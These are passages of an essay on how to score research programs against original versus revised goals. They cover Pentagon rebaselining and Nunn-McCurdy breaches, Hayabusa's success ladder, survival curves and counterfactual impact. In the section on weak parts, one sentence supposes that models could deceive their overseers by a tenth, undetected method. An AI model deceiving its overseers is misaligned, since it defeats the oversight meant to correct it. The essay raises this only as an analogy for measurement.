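In American defence purchasing, a baseline is the official plan for a weapon's cost, quantity, schedule and performance. When the original goals become unachievable, the Department of Defense can rebaseline the program, which means approving a new plan and measuring cost growth from that plan. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, compared the unit-cost growth that the department had reported against the latest baseline with the growth since the original one. The figures exclude inflation.

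| Program | Change since latest baseline | Change since original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| F/A-22 fighter | −0.33% over 4 months | +72% over 143 months |
| Javelin anti-tank missile | +4% over 34 months | +208% over 174 months |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | −4% over 87 months | +126% over 254 months |
| Marine Corps H-1 helicopter upgrades | −1% over 20 months | +102% over 87 months |

GAO picked these as striking examples, so they don't show the size of the typical gap. But rebaselining was common. Of the 81 programs the department reported on in 2003, 49 had rebaselined more than once, and the F/A-22 had done so 14 times by April 2004.

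GAO accepted that new baselines have a proper use. A manager can't run a program against a plan that everyone knows is impossible, and the latest baseline shows whether current work is on track. The problem was that Congress saw little besides the latest baseline. The department did report cost growth over a program's whole life, but it didn't adjust the figures for inflation.

Rebaselining also weakened the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, which requires the department to notify Congress when a program's cost per unit grows past set limits. The limits used to apply only to growth over the current baseline. A program that rebaselined each time its unit cost had risen by 14% would never have reached the lower limit of 15%, although five such rises compound to 93%.

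In 2006 Congress added a second comparison, with the original baseline. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* sets out the resulting double test.

| | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant breach | 15% or more | 30% or more |
| Critical breach | 25% or more | 50% or more |

Either comparison is enough for a breach. The program with repeated 14% rises would now have a significant breach at the third rise, when its unit cost was 48% above the original, and a critical breach at the fourth. Since 2009, the Secretary of Defense has had to cancel a program after a critical breach unless he or she certifies in writing that, among other things, national security depends on it.

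The new comparison had an immediate effect. According to GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), 13 of the 17 breaches in the reports for 2005 were against original baselines. The department itself counted 11 programs that had a significant breach only because the law changed, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Even these counts leave out many of the worst cases. *The Effect of the Nunn–McCurdy Amendment on Unit-Cost-Growth of Defense Acquisition Projects* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Spiers, 2010) found that 40 of the 85 major programs had cost growth large enough for a breach. In 25 of them, unit costs were more than 50% above the original baseline. The department didn't report those 25 as breaches, because Congress had let it replace their original baselines with the ones in force on 6 January 2006. Air & Space Forces Magazine's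 *Resetting the Baseline* counted 36 programs above their original baselines. It named the F-22A (formerly the F/A-22), in which GAO had already seen how rebaselining conceals cost growth, as one of the programs that avoided a reported breach this way.

The law still allows the department to revise an original baseline after a critical breach. The Sentinel nuclear missile is a current example. Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026) puts the first cost estimate at $77.7 billion and the estimate for a restructured program at $140.9 billion, an increase of 81%. Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon withdrew the program's approval and baselines after a critical breach in January 2024. The Air Force expects a new approval decision by the end of 2026,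 but Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reports that the new cost figures aren't ready.

If $140.9 billion became the new original baseline and the number of missiles stayed the same, the program could reach about $211 billion, 172% above the first estimate, before its next critical breach against that baseline. Anyone writing a history of research programs therefore has to keep the first plan in the record permanently, even if the funder later calls a different plan the original.

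Cuts in scope can look like savings. In 2002 the Comanche helicopter program reduced its planned purchase from 1,213 aircraft to 650. Its total cost fell by 13%, but the cost per helicopter rose by 62%. The law's focus on unit cost reveals this kind of cut, but it can also give a false alarm. The department once roughly halved its order for a small bomb after revising its estimate of how many it would use. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, yet the program still had a significant breach because the money already spent on development was now divided among fewer bombs.

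### Which rule fits which question

Comparing results with the original plan is the right way to estimate the chance that a program will meet its stated goal. In an invented record of 100 programs, 30 met their original goals, 25 missed them but did well on revised goals, and 45 did badly on both. Of the 25, 20 changed course early enough to pass under a split rating. The success rate is 30% by original goals, 50% by split rating and 55% by each program's final goal. A director who is about to promise a result to a board should start from 30%, because the higher figures include programs that delivered something other than their original goal.

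The same rule applies to programs that raised their goals. A program that met its original goal but missed a more ambitious later one still counts as a success. The Bank might mark it down, but doing so would penalise the program for raising its goal.

Neither institution's rule can be used to judge whether anyone will solve the problem in time, because both start from a program's own plan. Both also leave out deadlines, which matter most for this question. The Bank's evaluators ignored the Liberian extensions. The Nunn-McCurdy limits apply only to cost, so the delay in Sentinel's planned entry into service from 2029 to the early 2030s has not counted towards a breach.

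Scoring a program against its revised goal is likely to overstate how much the program raises the chance of a solution, because the team chose that goal after seeing what it could deliver. Scoring it against the original problem is safer.

The revised goals are most useful for judging what people gain if a program misses its original goal. The Rwandan project's high achievement rating on its final objectives suggests that trainees benefited, even though the project fell short of its original goal. A scorer can report that rating separately, without factoring in money.

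The overall split rating measures how well the lender and the team handled the project in the circumstances, which isn't one of the four questions. The current baseline suits managers and a funder who joins late. For that funder, the original goal is the one in force when it agreed to pay.

### When a revision deserves credit

People set a research program's goal when they know least about the subject, which weakens the case for scoring the program against its original goal. Some changes to the goal are improvements, and it would be a mistake to treat them all as failures.

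In a 1970 essay on a similar problem in the history of science, the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that we should judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme, instead of a single theory. Scientists in a programme hold on to a few central ideas, the "hard core", and adjust the assumptions around them when observations don't fit. Since they can always do this, adjusting is neither good nor bad in itself. Lakatos called a change progressive if the new version makes predictions that the old one didn't and observers then confirm at least some of them. A programme degenerates when its changes only explain away known facts.

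Uranus is the standard illustration. In the early nineteenth century it strayed from the path that Newton's theory implied. Astronomers kept the theory, proposed that an unseen planet was responsible, and calculated where it should be. In 1846 they found Neptune close to that position. Urbain Le Verrier, who had made one of those calculations, later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Both proposals were legitimate changes because they went beyond the known facts, but only the one about Neptune was confirmed.

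Lakatos was writing about theories, which make predictions, but his idea applies fairly well to the goals of a research program, which are promises. A new goal deserves credit when it commits the team to something it has not yet achieved, and the team then achieves it. A goal that only describes what the team already has is like a theory revised only to explain a fact that was already known. This leads to three tests.

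**Did the team announce the change before it had the results?** A team needs some results to learn from, so it may have seen evidence that the old goal was failing, but it should not yet have had evidence that it would meet the new one. The malaria team passes if it switches vaccines before testing the second one. The Liberian cuts of 2019 seem to fail, since the Bank based the new targets on progress up to then. The scorer needs the date of the formal change and the date of the first evidence about the new goal.

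A program whose new goal serves the same end as the old one has done the equivalent of keeping its hard core. To test for this, the scorer can ask whether the people who wanted the original result would accept the new one in its place. A health ministry that wants fewer infections might well accept a vaccine that stops transmission without protecting the person who receives it, but a company that wanted to protect its travelling staff would not. The answer depends on why the funder paid, so the scorer should look for that reason in the founding documents and not in the later announcement.

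**Is the new goal easier?** It is fairer to compare the goals' chances of success using what experts believed when the funder approved the program than using estimates made at the time of the change. By then, the team has learned that the old goal is harder than it had thought, so almost any sensible replacement would look easier. If experts would have given the two goals about the same chance at approval, the team has changed direction without becoming less ambitious. Moving a deadline later and changing nothing else always makes a goal easier. As at the World Bank, the team should have to make the case that its new goal is not easier.

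If a revision passes all three tests, the scorer can judge the program by the new goal instead of the old one. These cases will depend on judgment, so the scorer should report the success rate both with and without them. If the new goal was set before the results and serves the same end but is easier, the scorer judges the program on each goal separately and counts only the verdict on the original goal in the success rate.

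A program that fails the test on timing or purpose has missed its goal if it didn't deliver the original result. Anything else it produced counts as a gain from a missed goal. If a team openly took up a different problem, a scorer could treat the new work as a second program that began when the goal changed. The first program must then stay in the record as a failure, because otherwise teams could erase their failures by starting again.

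Lakatos's critics, including Paul Feyerabend, pointed out that a degenerating programme may recover later, so scientists can't use the distinction to decide when to give up. This matters less for scoring programs that have ended, but it makes the tests hard to use on a program that is still running, because the scorer doesn't yet know whether the team will achieve its new goal.

### Does scoring by original goals punish learning?

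A program leader could object that this scoring rewards stubbornness. A team that discovers in its second year that its goal is impossible, and switches to a better one, gets the same mark as a team that wastes ten years on the impossible goal. If funders adopt such scores, teams will learn to ignore bad news or to promise very little from the start.

The worry about incentives is reasonable for programs that are still running, since people do change their plans to suit a measure. The Congressional Research Service cites a media report in which the manager of a Marine Corps helicopter program said the program had cut its planned purchase from 105 aircraft to 58 to avoid a critical breach. A funder that wants its current teams to respond to evidence should not base their renewal on the original goal alone, and something like the split rating may serve it better. Scoring programs that ended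 decades ago by their original goals can't make their teams more stubborn, because the work is already over.

The mark helps a funder estimate how often programs deliver what they promise at the start. It isn't a judgment of how sensibly the team behaved. If good teams often discover that their first goal was wrong, the funder needs to know this before relying on the next team's first goal, and counting those discoveries as successes would hide it.

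If the scorer records separate verdicts on the original and revised goals, the record still reflects what a program learned. In the invented set of 100 programs, 30 met their original goals, and 25 of the other 70 (36%) did well on revised ones. A funder could conclude that a similar program has a 30% chance of delivering what it promises and, if it doesn't, roughly a one in three chance of delivering something else of value. A combined success rate of 55% would make the teams look better, but the funder couldn't tell from it which of these outcomes to expect.

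The objection is strongest when the original goal turns out to serve its purpose poorly. Suppose the malaria team learned in 2024 that its vaccine worked only against a strain that was dying out, carried on anyway, and met its 80% target against that strain in 2030. It would count as having met its stated goal, while a team that had switched to the common strain and reached 70% would not. The scorer should record both verdicts as they stand, but should not use them to decide which team did more against malaria, because that depends on how many infections each vaccine prevented.

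## Scoring partial and late delivery

Many programs keep their original goal but achieve only part of it, or achieve all of it years late. A scorer can record such a result in four ways:

- pass or fail, where anything short of the full goal is a fail
- a success ladder, which is a ranked list of levels of achievement that the team fixes before the work starts
- the fraction completed, meaning the share of the goal's parts that the team finished
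- the share of intended value, meaning how much of the benefit the funder was paying for has arrived.

These methods can give very different marks to the same program, as a Japanese space mission shows.

### Hayabusa's ladder

In May 2003 Japan launched Hayabusa, a small spacecraft, to collect material from the surface of an asteroid and bring it back to Earth, which no space agency had done before. The craft travelled on ion engines, which produce thrust by expelling charged gas. Such engines can run for years, but their thrust is tiny. JAXA, the Japanese space agency, compared the force of three of Hayabusa's engines to the weight of two one-yen coins.

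The agency gave the mission a ladder with points for each milestone.

| Milestone | Points | When Hayabusa reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Ion engines operate | 50 | 2003 |
| Ion engines operate for more than 1,000 hours | 100 | Before May 2004 |
| Craft gains speed by swinging past Earth, using ion engines | 150 | May 2004 |
| Craft meets the asteroid Itokawa by autonomous navigation | 200 | September 2005 |
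| Scientific observation of Itokawa | 250 | September to November 2005 |
| Touchdown and sample collection | 275 | November 2005 (sample confirmed in 2010) |
| Team recovers the capsule on Earth | 400 | June 2010 |
| Team obtains a sample for analysis | 500 | November 2010 |

Hayabusa scored 500 points. A full score was 100, so the mission ended with five times full marks.

A strict scorer would want to see this ladder in a document from before the launch. The points appear on a JAXA page from November 2009, when the craft was already on its way home. At least some of the wording was written after the launch, because the asteroid wasn't named Itokawa until August 2003. The 1,000-hour criterion has better support. In *IPMU Interview with Junichiro Kawaguchi* (Turner, 2010), Kawaguchi, the project manager, said that the team had proposed the mission to the government in 1995 as a demonstration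 of ion engines, and that 1,000 hours of operation was its "minimum success criterion" at the time.

"Full marks" and "minimum success" are very different descriptions of the same milestone. If the government approved only an engine test, Hayabusa met its original goal before it reached the asteroid. *Summary of the 25000 Hour Round-Trip Ion Drive of Hayabusa* (Koizumi, Shimizu and colleagues, 2010) reports that the engines had run for about 25,000 hours by March 2010, but the extra time earned no points. The team clearly wanted more than an engine test. In December 2005 Kawaguchi told reporters that returning to Earth was the mission. The record should therefore include a separate verdict for each goal, as for Japan's Fifth Generation project.

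Kawaguchi's account suggests how much the two goals differed in difficulty. The team made no formal estimate of the risks, but it supposed that each stage had about a 50% chance of success, and each stage depended on the one before. If we count three stages (ion propulsion, touchdown with sampling, and re-entry), the chance of completing the mission was 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Someone who counted every mission with at least 100 points as a success would be measuring how often teams reach a goal they have a 50% chance of reaching, and might then apply that rate to a proposal whose chance of success is closer to 12.5%.

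Setting the minimum low was an honest way to warn the government that the sample might never arrive, and it gave the mission something to show for the money if that happened. The low minimum is misleading only when a scorer treats it as the goal.

Hayabusa also lost no points on the ladder when its small hopping lander missed the asteroid or when the mission returned late. 矢島 (2012), writing for a company that helped develop the sampling device, gives the planned return date as 2007, three years before the capsule landed.

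The sampling milestone was ambiguous too. Hayabusa was supposed to fire a small projectile into the surface and catch the debris, but a programming error stopped it from firing. Some dust got in anyway, and the team recovered about 1,500 grains, most less than a hundredth of a millimetre across. That was enough for the last 100 points because the ladder had no minimum amount, but a scorer who had expected the device to work as designed could have called the sampling a failure.

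JAXA used success criteria again for Hayabusa2, which brought back material from another asteroid in 2020. According to *小惑星探査機「はやぶさ２」プロジェクト終了審査の結果について* (國中 and 津田, 2022), a report on JAXA's own closing review, the mission met all of them up to the "extra success" level. Two top scores in a row could mean that the teams were excellent or that the top level was set too low. A low top level is unlikely for the first mission, given the long odds Kawaguchi described. To judge whether it was too low for Hayabusa2, a scorer would need an outside estimate of how hard that level looked before launch.

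### Four methods applied to one mission

The Hayabusa mission nearly ended in December 2005, when a fuel leak set the craft tumbling and the team lost contact with it for about seven weeks. SpaceNews wrote in an editorial that JAXA could have declared victory even if the mission had ended there, because of the close encounter and the data from it. Whether that would have been fair depends on the scoring method.

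| Method | Score if the mission had ended in December 2005 | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on 1,000 engine hours | Pass | Pass |
| Pass or fail on returning a sample | Fail | Pass, but three years late |
| Success ladder | 250 points | 500 points |
| Fraction completed, using JAXA's five aims | 3 of 5 (60%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Share of value to an engineer (invented weights) | 80% | 100% |
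| Share of value to an asteroid scientist (invented weights) | 30% | 100% |

The fraction completed depends on how someone divides the goal. JAXA's magazine listed five aims for Hayabusa: travelling on ion engines, navigating autonomously, collecting a sample, combining ion engines with a swing past Earth, and returning a capsule. Hayabusa had achieved three of the five, or 60%, by December 2005. But 矢島 listed four aims, with no separate entry for the swing past Earth, which lowers the fraction to 2 of 4, or 50%. A scorer should therefore use the divisions in the original documents and be wary of a long list of easy parts.

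Ladder points only put the milestones in order, so 250 out of 500 doesn't mean half a success. Landing and collecting a sample added 25 points, half as much as each earlier milestone, although Kawaguchi stressed to JAXA's magazine how difficult landing was and said it was harder than sampling. The points therefore don't track difficulty closely, and there is no reason to assume they track value. Reporting how many programs reached each level is safer than averaging their points.

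To assign each result its share of the value, I would need to know what the funder wanted. The table uses two invented funders, an engineer and a scientist, to show how much this matters. The engineer puts 70% of the value on the engines and navigation, 10% on observing the asteroid and 20% on the returned sample. The scientist puts 10%, 20% and 70% on the same three results.

### When several conditions must all hold

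A pass-or-fail score gets stricter with each condition the scorer adds. In a hypothetical group of programs, 50% stay within budget, 40% finish on time and 60% deliver the promised benefits. If these outcomes were independent, only 12% of the programs would do all three (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6). They are rarely independent, since a late program usually has to pay its staff for longer. The share that does all three could be as high as 40%, if every program that finished on time also met the other two conditions, or as low as zero.

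Bent Flyvbjerg, the Oxford expert Kahneman deferred to on reference classes, has found this pattern in real projects. Few large projects keep to both their budget and their schedule, and far fewer also deliver the benefits their planners promised. Most of the bridges and railways that miss one of these three conditions still open, so a low success rate of this kind doesn't mean that large projects seldom produce anything useful.

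The scorer should publish the rate for each condition as well as the combined rate, and should combine only the conditions that the question requires. If the question is whether anyone will solve a problem in time, also requiring projects to stay within budget would make success look rarer without making the estimate more relevant.

### Thresholds and weak parts

Partial credit is reasonable when each step towards the goal brings a similar benefit, but some results are worth little until they pass a threshold. Suppose a program aims to make 80% of a population immune to a disease. Each case would infect four other people if nobody were immune, so the disease dies out once more than 75% of people are immune (1 − 1/4). A charity values every person protected, but a health ministry wants to close its treatment clinics for good, which it can do only if the disease disappears.

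| People immune | Fraction of target reached | Value to the charity | Value to the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 60% immunity, the fraction completed describes the charity's benefit well but greatly overstates the ministry's. Pass-or-fail scoring understates the charity's benefit, because it leaves out the people the program protected. It can even mislead the ministry, because a program that reached 78% would miss its target even though the disease would still die out.

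The weakest part of a program can also decide its value. Kawaguchi told Turner that Hayabusa's ion engines, autonomous navigation and re-entry capsule all worked very well, but that the reaction wheels, a much more basic technology for keeping the craft pointed the right way, failed. An average score across the parts would have been high even though the whole mission was in danger. Similarly, an alignment team might learn to detect nine of the ten known ways a model could deceive its overseers, but most of the danger may remain if models can still use the tenth.

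Before giving partial credit, a scorer has to find out how a program's value depends on how much of it was completed. If the founding documents don't settle this, the scorer can report two results, one assuming that value rises gradually with completion and one assuming that it appears only at a threshold. Neither result is a probability of success, so the scorer can't simply count a program that is 75% complete as three quarters of a success when calculating a prior.

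### How the standard decides the date

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the sequence of human DNA, began in 1990 with a plan to finish within 15 years. Scientists celebrated a finished or nearly finished sequence three times.

| Date | Standard reached | Compared with a 2005 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | A working draft of about 90% of the gene-rich part of the genome, with many gaps | Five years early |
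| April 2003 | About 99% of the gene-rich part, at 99.99% accuracy, with fewer than 400 gaps | Two years early |
| March 2022 | Every chromosome except the Y, from end to end without gaps | 17 years late |

The missing part in 2003 was about 8% of the genome. Much of it consists of long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't piece together. A separate group, the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, filled them in with newer machines that read much longer pieces of DNA.

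Whether the project met its goal depends on what its founders meant by "the sequence". A scorer should look for the definition in the 1990 plan. If it is unclear from the plan whether the repetitive stretches counted, the scorer should leave the entry for the standard blank and record both the 2003 and 2022 dates. The answer to whether anyone had read the whole genome by 2005 should still be "no", however good the 2003 sequence was.

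The 2000 draft is harder to justify as a completion date, since its makers called it a draft. It was still useful, because researchers could start looking for genes in it. A scale with three levels (the draft, the gene-rich sequence and the gapless sequence) would have recorded each stage without an argument over the word "complete".

### A result that arrives late

The National Ignition Facility fires lasers at a capsule of hydrogen fuel to start nuclear fusion. Its National Ignition Campaign began in 2006 and aimed to achieve ignition by the end of September 2012. Ignition is usually defined as getting more energy out of the fusion reaction than the lasers deliver to the target. The campaign ended without achieving it.

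On 5 December 2022, researchers at the same facility delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser energy and got 3.15 megajoules back, reaching the goal ten years and two months late. The date of success depends on the definition of ignition. Some physicists count a shot from August 2021, which met a different definition but released less energy than the lasers delivered.

The campaign failed to meet its stated goal, and the 2022 shot doesn't change that. The wider effort to achieve ignition at the facility succeeded late. The locked record should state which of the two is being scored, along with the goal. The date of scoring also matters. A historian who scored the effort in 2013 would have recorded that nobody had achieved ignition at the facility, and a reader in 2023 would need to know that the score was ten years old.

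Delays are easier to compare as multiples of the planned time. Hayabusa took about seven years instead of four, or about 1.75 times as long. Ignition took more than 16 years instead of about six, or more than two and a half times as long. A funder could use these multiples to judge a new program's schedule. However, the funder should not calculate them from successful programs alone, because a program that never delivers has no final multiple.

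How much a delay matters depends on how the result will be used. The dust that Hayabusa brought back had lain on the asteroid's surface for about eight million years, and the mission's three-year delay made little difference to what scientists could learn from it. But a safety method may be nearly worthless if it arrives after companies have deployed the system it was meant for. The record should therefore give the date of the result next to the deadline, so that readers can apply their own cut-off. Estimating a program's counterfactual impact includes estimating the value of getting a result earlier.

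### Programs that are still running

A program still working towards its goal before the deadline has neither succeeded nor failed. Hayabusa was in this position when JAXA lost contact with it in December 2005. JAXA estimated a 60% to 70% chance of hearing from the craft again within a year, so recording the mission as a failure then would have been premature, and it would also have proved wrong.

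Leaving running programs out of the record biases it toward quick successes, because slow programs that might succeed later are missing. A time-to-success curve avoids this bias by including running programs for as long as anyone has observed them. It shows the estimated share of programs that succeed within any given number of years of starting.

To calculate the curve for ten hypothetical programs, the scorer starts by giving each a weight of 10 percentage points. When a program succeeds, the scorer adds its weight to the success total. When a funder cancels a program, its weight stays in the failure total. When a running program's record ends at the present day, the scorer divides its weight equally among the programs with longer records that were still active at the same age, because their later history is the best available evidence of what will happen to it.

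| Program | What happened | Weight at that point | Total success so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Succeeded in year 3 | 10 | 10% |
| B | Cancelled in year 4 | 10 | 10% |
| C | Succeeded in year 6 | 10 | 20% |
| D | Cancelled in year 7 | 10 | 20% |
| E | Still running after 8 years | 10, shared among F to J | 20% |
| F | Succeeded in year 9 | 12 | 32% |
| G | Still running after 10 years | 12, shared among H to J | 32% |
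| H | Succeeded in year 12 | 16 | 48% |
| I | Cancelled in year 13 | 16 | 48% |
| J | Still running after 15 years | 16 | 48% |

Splitting Program E's 10 points among the five remaining programs adds 2 points to each, raising their weights to 12. Splitting Program G's 12 points among the last three programs then adds 4 points to each. The estimated chance of success within 12 years is 48%. Counting the three running programs as failures would give 40% (4 of 10), and dropping them would give 57% (4 of 7).

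Treating the cancelled programs as still running would be a serious mistake. The scorer would then share out the weights of B and D as well, which would raise the 12-year estimate from 48% to 58%. This assumes that B and D had the same chance of later success as the surviving programs, when they had none. Software for the common Kaplan–Meier survival curve will produce the same error if someone enters cancelled programs as incomplete records. The table uses a cumulative incidence curve, which treats cancellation as a separate way for a program to end.

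A forecast of whether a new program will deliver should count cancelled programs as failures, because the new program could be cancelled too. Funders sometimes cancel good research for reasons unrelated to its prospects. In 1993, for example, the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, largely because of its cost. Sharing out the weight of such a program can help to estimate how often research would succeed if nobody ever cut its funding.

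Deadlines simplify some of these cases. If all ten programs had promised a result within ten years, G and J would have missed the deadline even though they are still running, and H's success in year 12 would count as late. Only E would be undecided. The curve gives a 32% chance of success by year 10, and a director promising a result in ten years should start from that figure instead of the 48%.

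Many programs end without an announcement. A team may stop working on the original goal while its website stays up, and an unwary scorer will list the program as running for decades. It is better to date the end to the last year anyone received money to pursue that goal. If the team formally switched to a different goal, the scorer can treat the original one as cancelled on that date.

The curve also assumes that newer programs resemble what older ones were like at the same age. If recent programs have taken on harder problems, the later history of F to J will make E look too promising. With only ten programs, the 95% margin of error on the 48% is roughly 30 points in either direction, and the curve after year 10 is based on just three programs.

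## Estimating what would have happened anyway

A program can meet its original goal on time and still make little difference, because somebody else would have delivered the same result. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. To estimate it, a scorer has to work out three things about the world without the program:

- whether the result would have come at all
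- when it would have come
- what form it would have taken.

Suppose a charity releases a free blood test for a cancer in 2030. Without the charity, the test might never have existed, or a company might have released it in 2033, or in 2030 at a price few hospitals could afford. The charity made a difference in each case, but a historian would need different evidence to establish each difference.

### Independent discoveries

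The usual evidence that a result would have come anyway is that several people reached it independently. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray got to the patent office, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025). In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries with more than one independent originator. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Kelly (2010) quotes one of their examples, the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. Ogburn and Thomas thought somebody was bound to combine railways and electric motors, since both already existed.

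Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, went further in 1961. In a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so the ones made only once are the cases that need explaining. This is hard to test because other researchers have little reason to keep looking for a discovery after somebody publishes it. A discovery with one author may be one that others would have made later if it had not been published.

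Merton (1963) also pointed out, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, that a list of successes doesn't show that a discovery was inevitable, because historians know who made it but usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. If two teams out of three found the answer, the next team would probably find it too. If only two out of two hundred did, the discovery was much less certain, but the list would look the same.

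Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objected that such lists show only that independent discovery is possible, because they don't come from a full survey of ideas. He collected several attempts to measure how often it happens.

| Field | What researchers counted | Share discovered independently |
|---|---|---|
| Four sciences, 1966 | Academics who said a rival had already beaten them to their current project (1.2%), doubled because projects are on average half finished | About 2.5% |
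| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | Proteins whose structure two teams were working out separately, according to confidential deposits in a shared database | 2.9% |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | New technical terms that more than one paper introduced in the same year | 5.6%, which Clancy thought too high |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | Formal disputes over who invented something first | About 0.02% |

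Clancy then estimated how long it would take somebody else to publish an idea that a researcher dropped. If the chance of that is 2% to 3% in any year, the chance that nobody publishes it in 20 years is between 0.97^20 and 0.98^20, or 54% to 67%. If a project takes two years and the 2% to 3% applies to each two-year period, the chance that nobody publishes it rises to between 74% and 82%. On these figures, most dropped ideas would still be unpublished after 20 years.

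He named two weaknesses in this calculation. The yearly chance may change as knowledge accumulates, and the calculation treats all ideas alike. The second matters more for ambitious programs, which tend to work on problems that many people already consider important. Clancy concluded that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big.

An average can hide large differences between problems. Suppose a tenth of the problems in a field are crowded and each has a 29% chance of being solved each year, while nobody works on the rest. The average is 2.9% a year, the same as in structural biology, but a crowded problem has an 82% chance of being solved within five years and the others have none. A scorer has to find out which group the program's problem belonged to before using such an average.

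Wars have occasionally separated scientists for long enough to show what one community fails to find without the other. During the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and research topics on the two sides steadily diverged. For the Cold War, which lasted longer, Clancy cites the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact with the Soviet Union improved, he learned that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems, while the many able mathematicians in the United States had been working on other things.

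### A rival close behind

The race to sequence the human genome is a good test of how much we can infer from a rival's finishing date. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, later named Celera, would sequence the genome within three years. Within months the leaders of the public Human Genome Project moved their finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a working draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 they moved the draft up to spring 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000.

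Celera had a draft genome in the same month as the public project, but it had combined its own data with sequences that the project had released for free. Leaders of the public project later argued that Celera had not produced an independent genome, which Celera's scientists disputed. If the critics were right, a draft would have taken longer without the public project, and the project made more difference than the matching dates suggest.

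The public project was also responding to Celera. Competition probably explains some of the two years it gained on its old deadline, though better sequencing machines must explain some too. A scorer can't assume that either side would have finished on the same date without the other.

Celera's version would also have been less open, because the company restricted the use of its data and charged for access. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) studies genes that Celera sequenced first and controlled until the public project sequenced them again. It estimates that Celera's control reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20% to 30%. Even if Celera had needed no help and finished on the same day, the public project would still have mattered by making the sequence free.

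In November 1915 the mathematician David Hilbert arrived at the central equations of general relativity within days of Albert Einstein. But that summer Einstein had lectured on his unfinished theory in Göttingen, where Hilbert worked. Hilbert's work is therefore good evidence that someone else would soon have completed the last step, but weak evidence that anyone would have started on the theory without Einstein.

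### Discoveries with no near rival

People dispute most proposed examples of discoveries that nobody else was close to making, on similar grounds. Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance are among the better candidates. He published them in 1866, and hardly anyone took notice until 1900, when several botanists reached similar results. Because biologists ignored his work, they carried on roughly as they would have if he had never published, and they took 34 years to catch up.

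Mendel was decades ahead of any rival, but he made little difference to when biologists learned the laws of inheritance, because his work had little effect until other people repeated it. A program can have the same problem if it produces a remarkable result that nobody uses, so the scorer should look at when people adopted a result as well as when the program finished it.

Natural selection is listed as a multiple discovery because Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both proposed it, but that doesn't guarantee that a third person would have done so without them. Nautilus' *If Not Darwin, Who?* looked for someone who could have replaced them both and found no one. The historian James Lennox told the magazine that a very different theory of evolution might equally well have won.

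Someone else would almost certainly have found the structure of DNA soon if James Watson and Francis Crick had not. Rosalind Franklin's notebooks show that she had worked out much of it just before Watson and Crick showed her their model in 1953. Aaron Klug, who studied the notebooks, agreed with Crick that she would have solved the structure, but thought the results would have come out gradually rather than in one short paper. This difference would probably have mattered little to most biologists.

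Estimates of what would have happened anyway are educated guesses by people who know the outcome, and they depend on how broadly someone describes the result. "A theory of evolution" would have come without Darwin, since several were already in circulation, but natural selection as he presented it might have taken much longer. A scorer can use the description in the program's original goal to avoid choosing a convenient one afterwards.

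### Comparing winners with narrow losers

Grant competitions offer much better evidence, because funders reject many applicants who are nearly as good as the winners. If a funder ranks eleven proposals and pays for the top two, the second and third applicants are probably similar, so the third's later career gives a fair idea of what would have happened to the second without the money. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design, and it works only if nobody can move a favoured applicant across the funding cutoff.

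Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied all applications for the standard research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. The NIH sometimes funded proposals out of ranked order, so simply comparing winners and losers could have been misleading. Jacob and Lefgren therefore used only the differences in applicants' chances of winning that came from which side of the funding line they fell on. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to one additional publication over the next five years, a 7% increase, which implies that applicants would have published about 14 papers without it. The effect was probably small because scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant could often find money elsewhere.

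Small energy firms in the United States responded very differently. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, used the department's confidential rankings of firms that applied for research grants between 1995 and 2013. An average competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 awards, and the officials who ranked the firms didn't know where the cutoff would fall. A first-stage grant of up to $150,000 had these effects:

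- The firm's later patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them, rose by about 250%, relative to an average of 12.
- Its workforce grew by about 19% more than it otherwise would have.
- Its revenue was about 15% higher.

*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version of the work, found that an award raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%.

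The department's second-stage grants were worth up to $1 million but had less effect than the first-stage grants. They doubled citation-weighted patents, relative to an average of 20, and had no significant effect on jobs, pay or revenue. Each competition had too few applicants for a near-miss comparison, so Howell compared winners with losers directly, which would tend to exaggerate the benefit. Many promising firms may also have left the program before the second stage. Howell's later summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, reports that almost 40% of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage.

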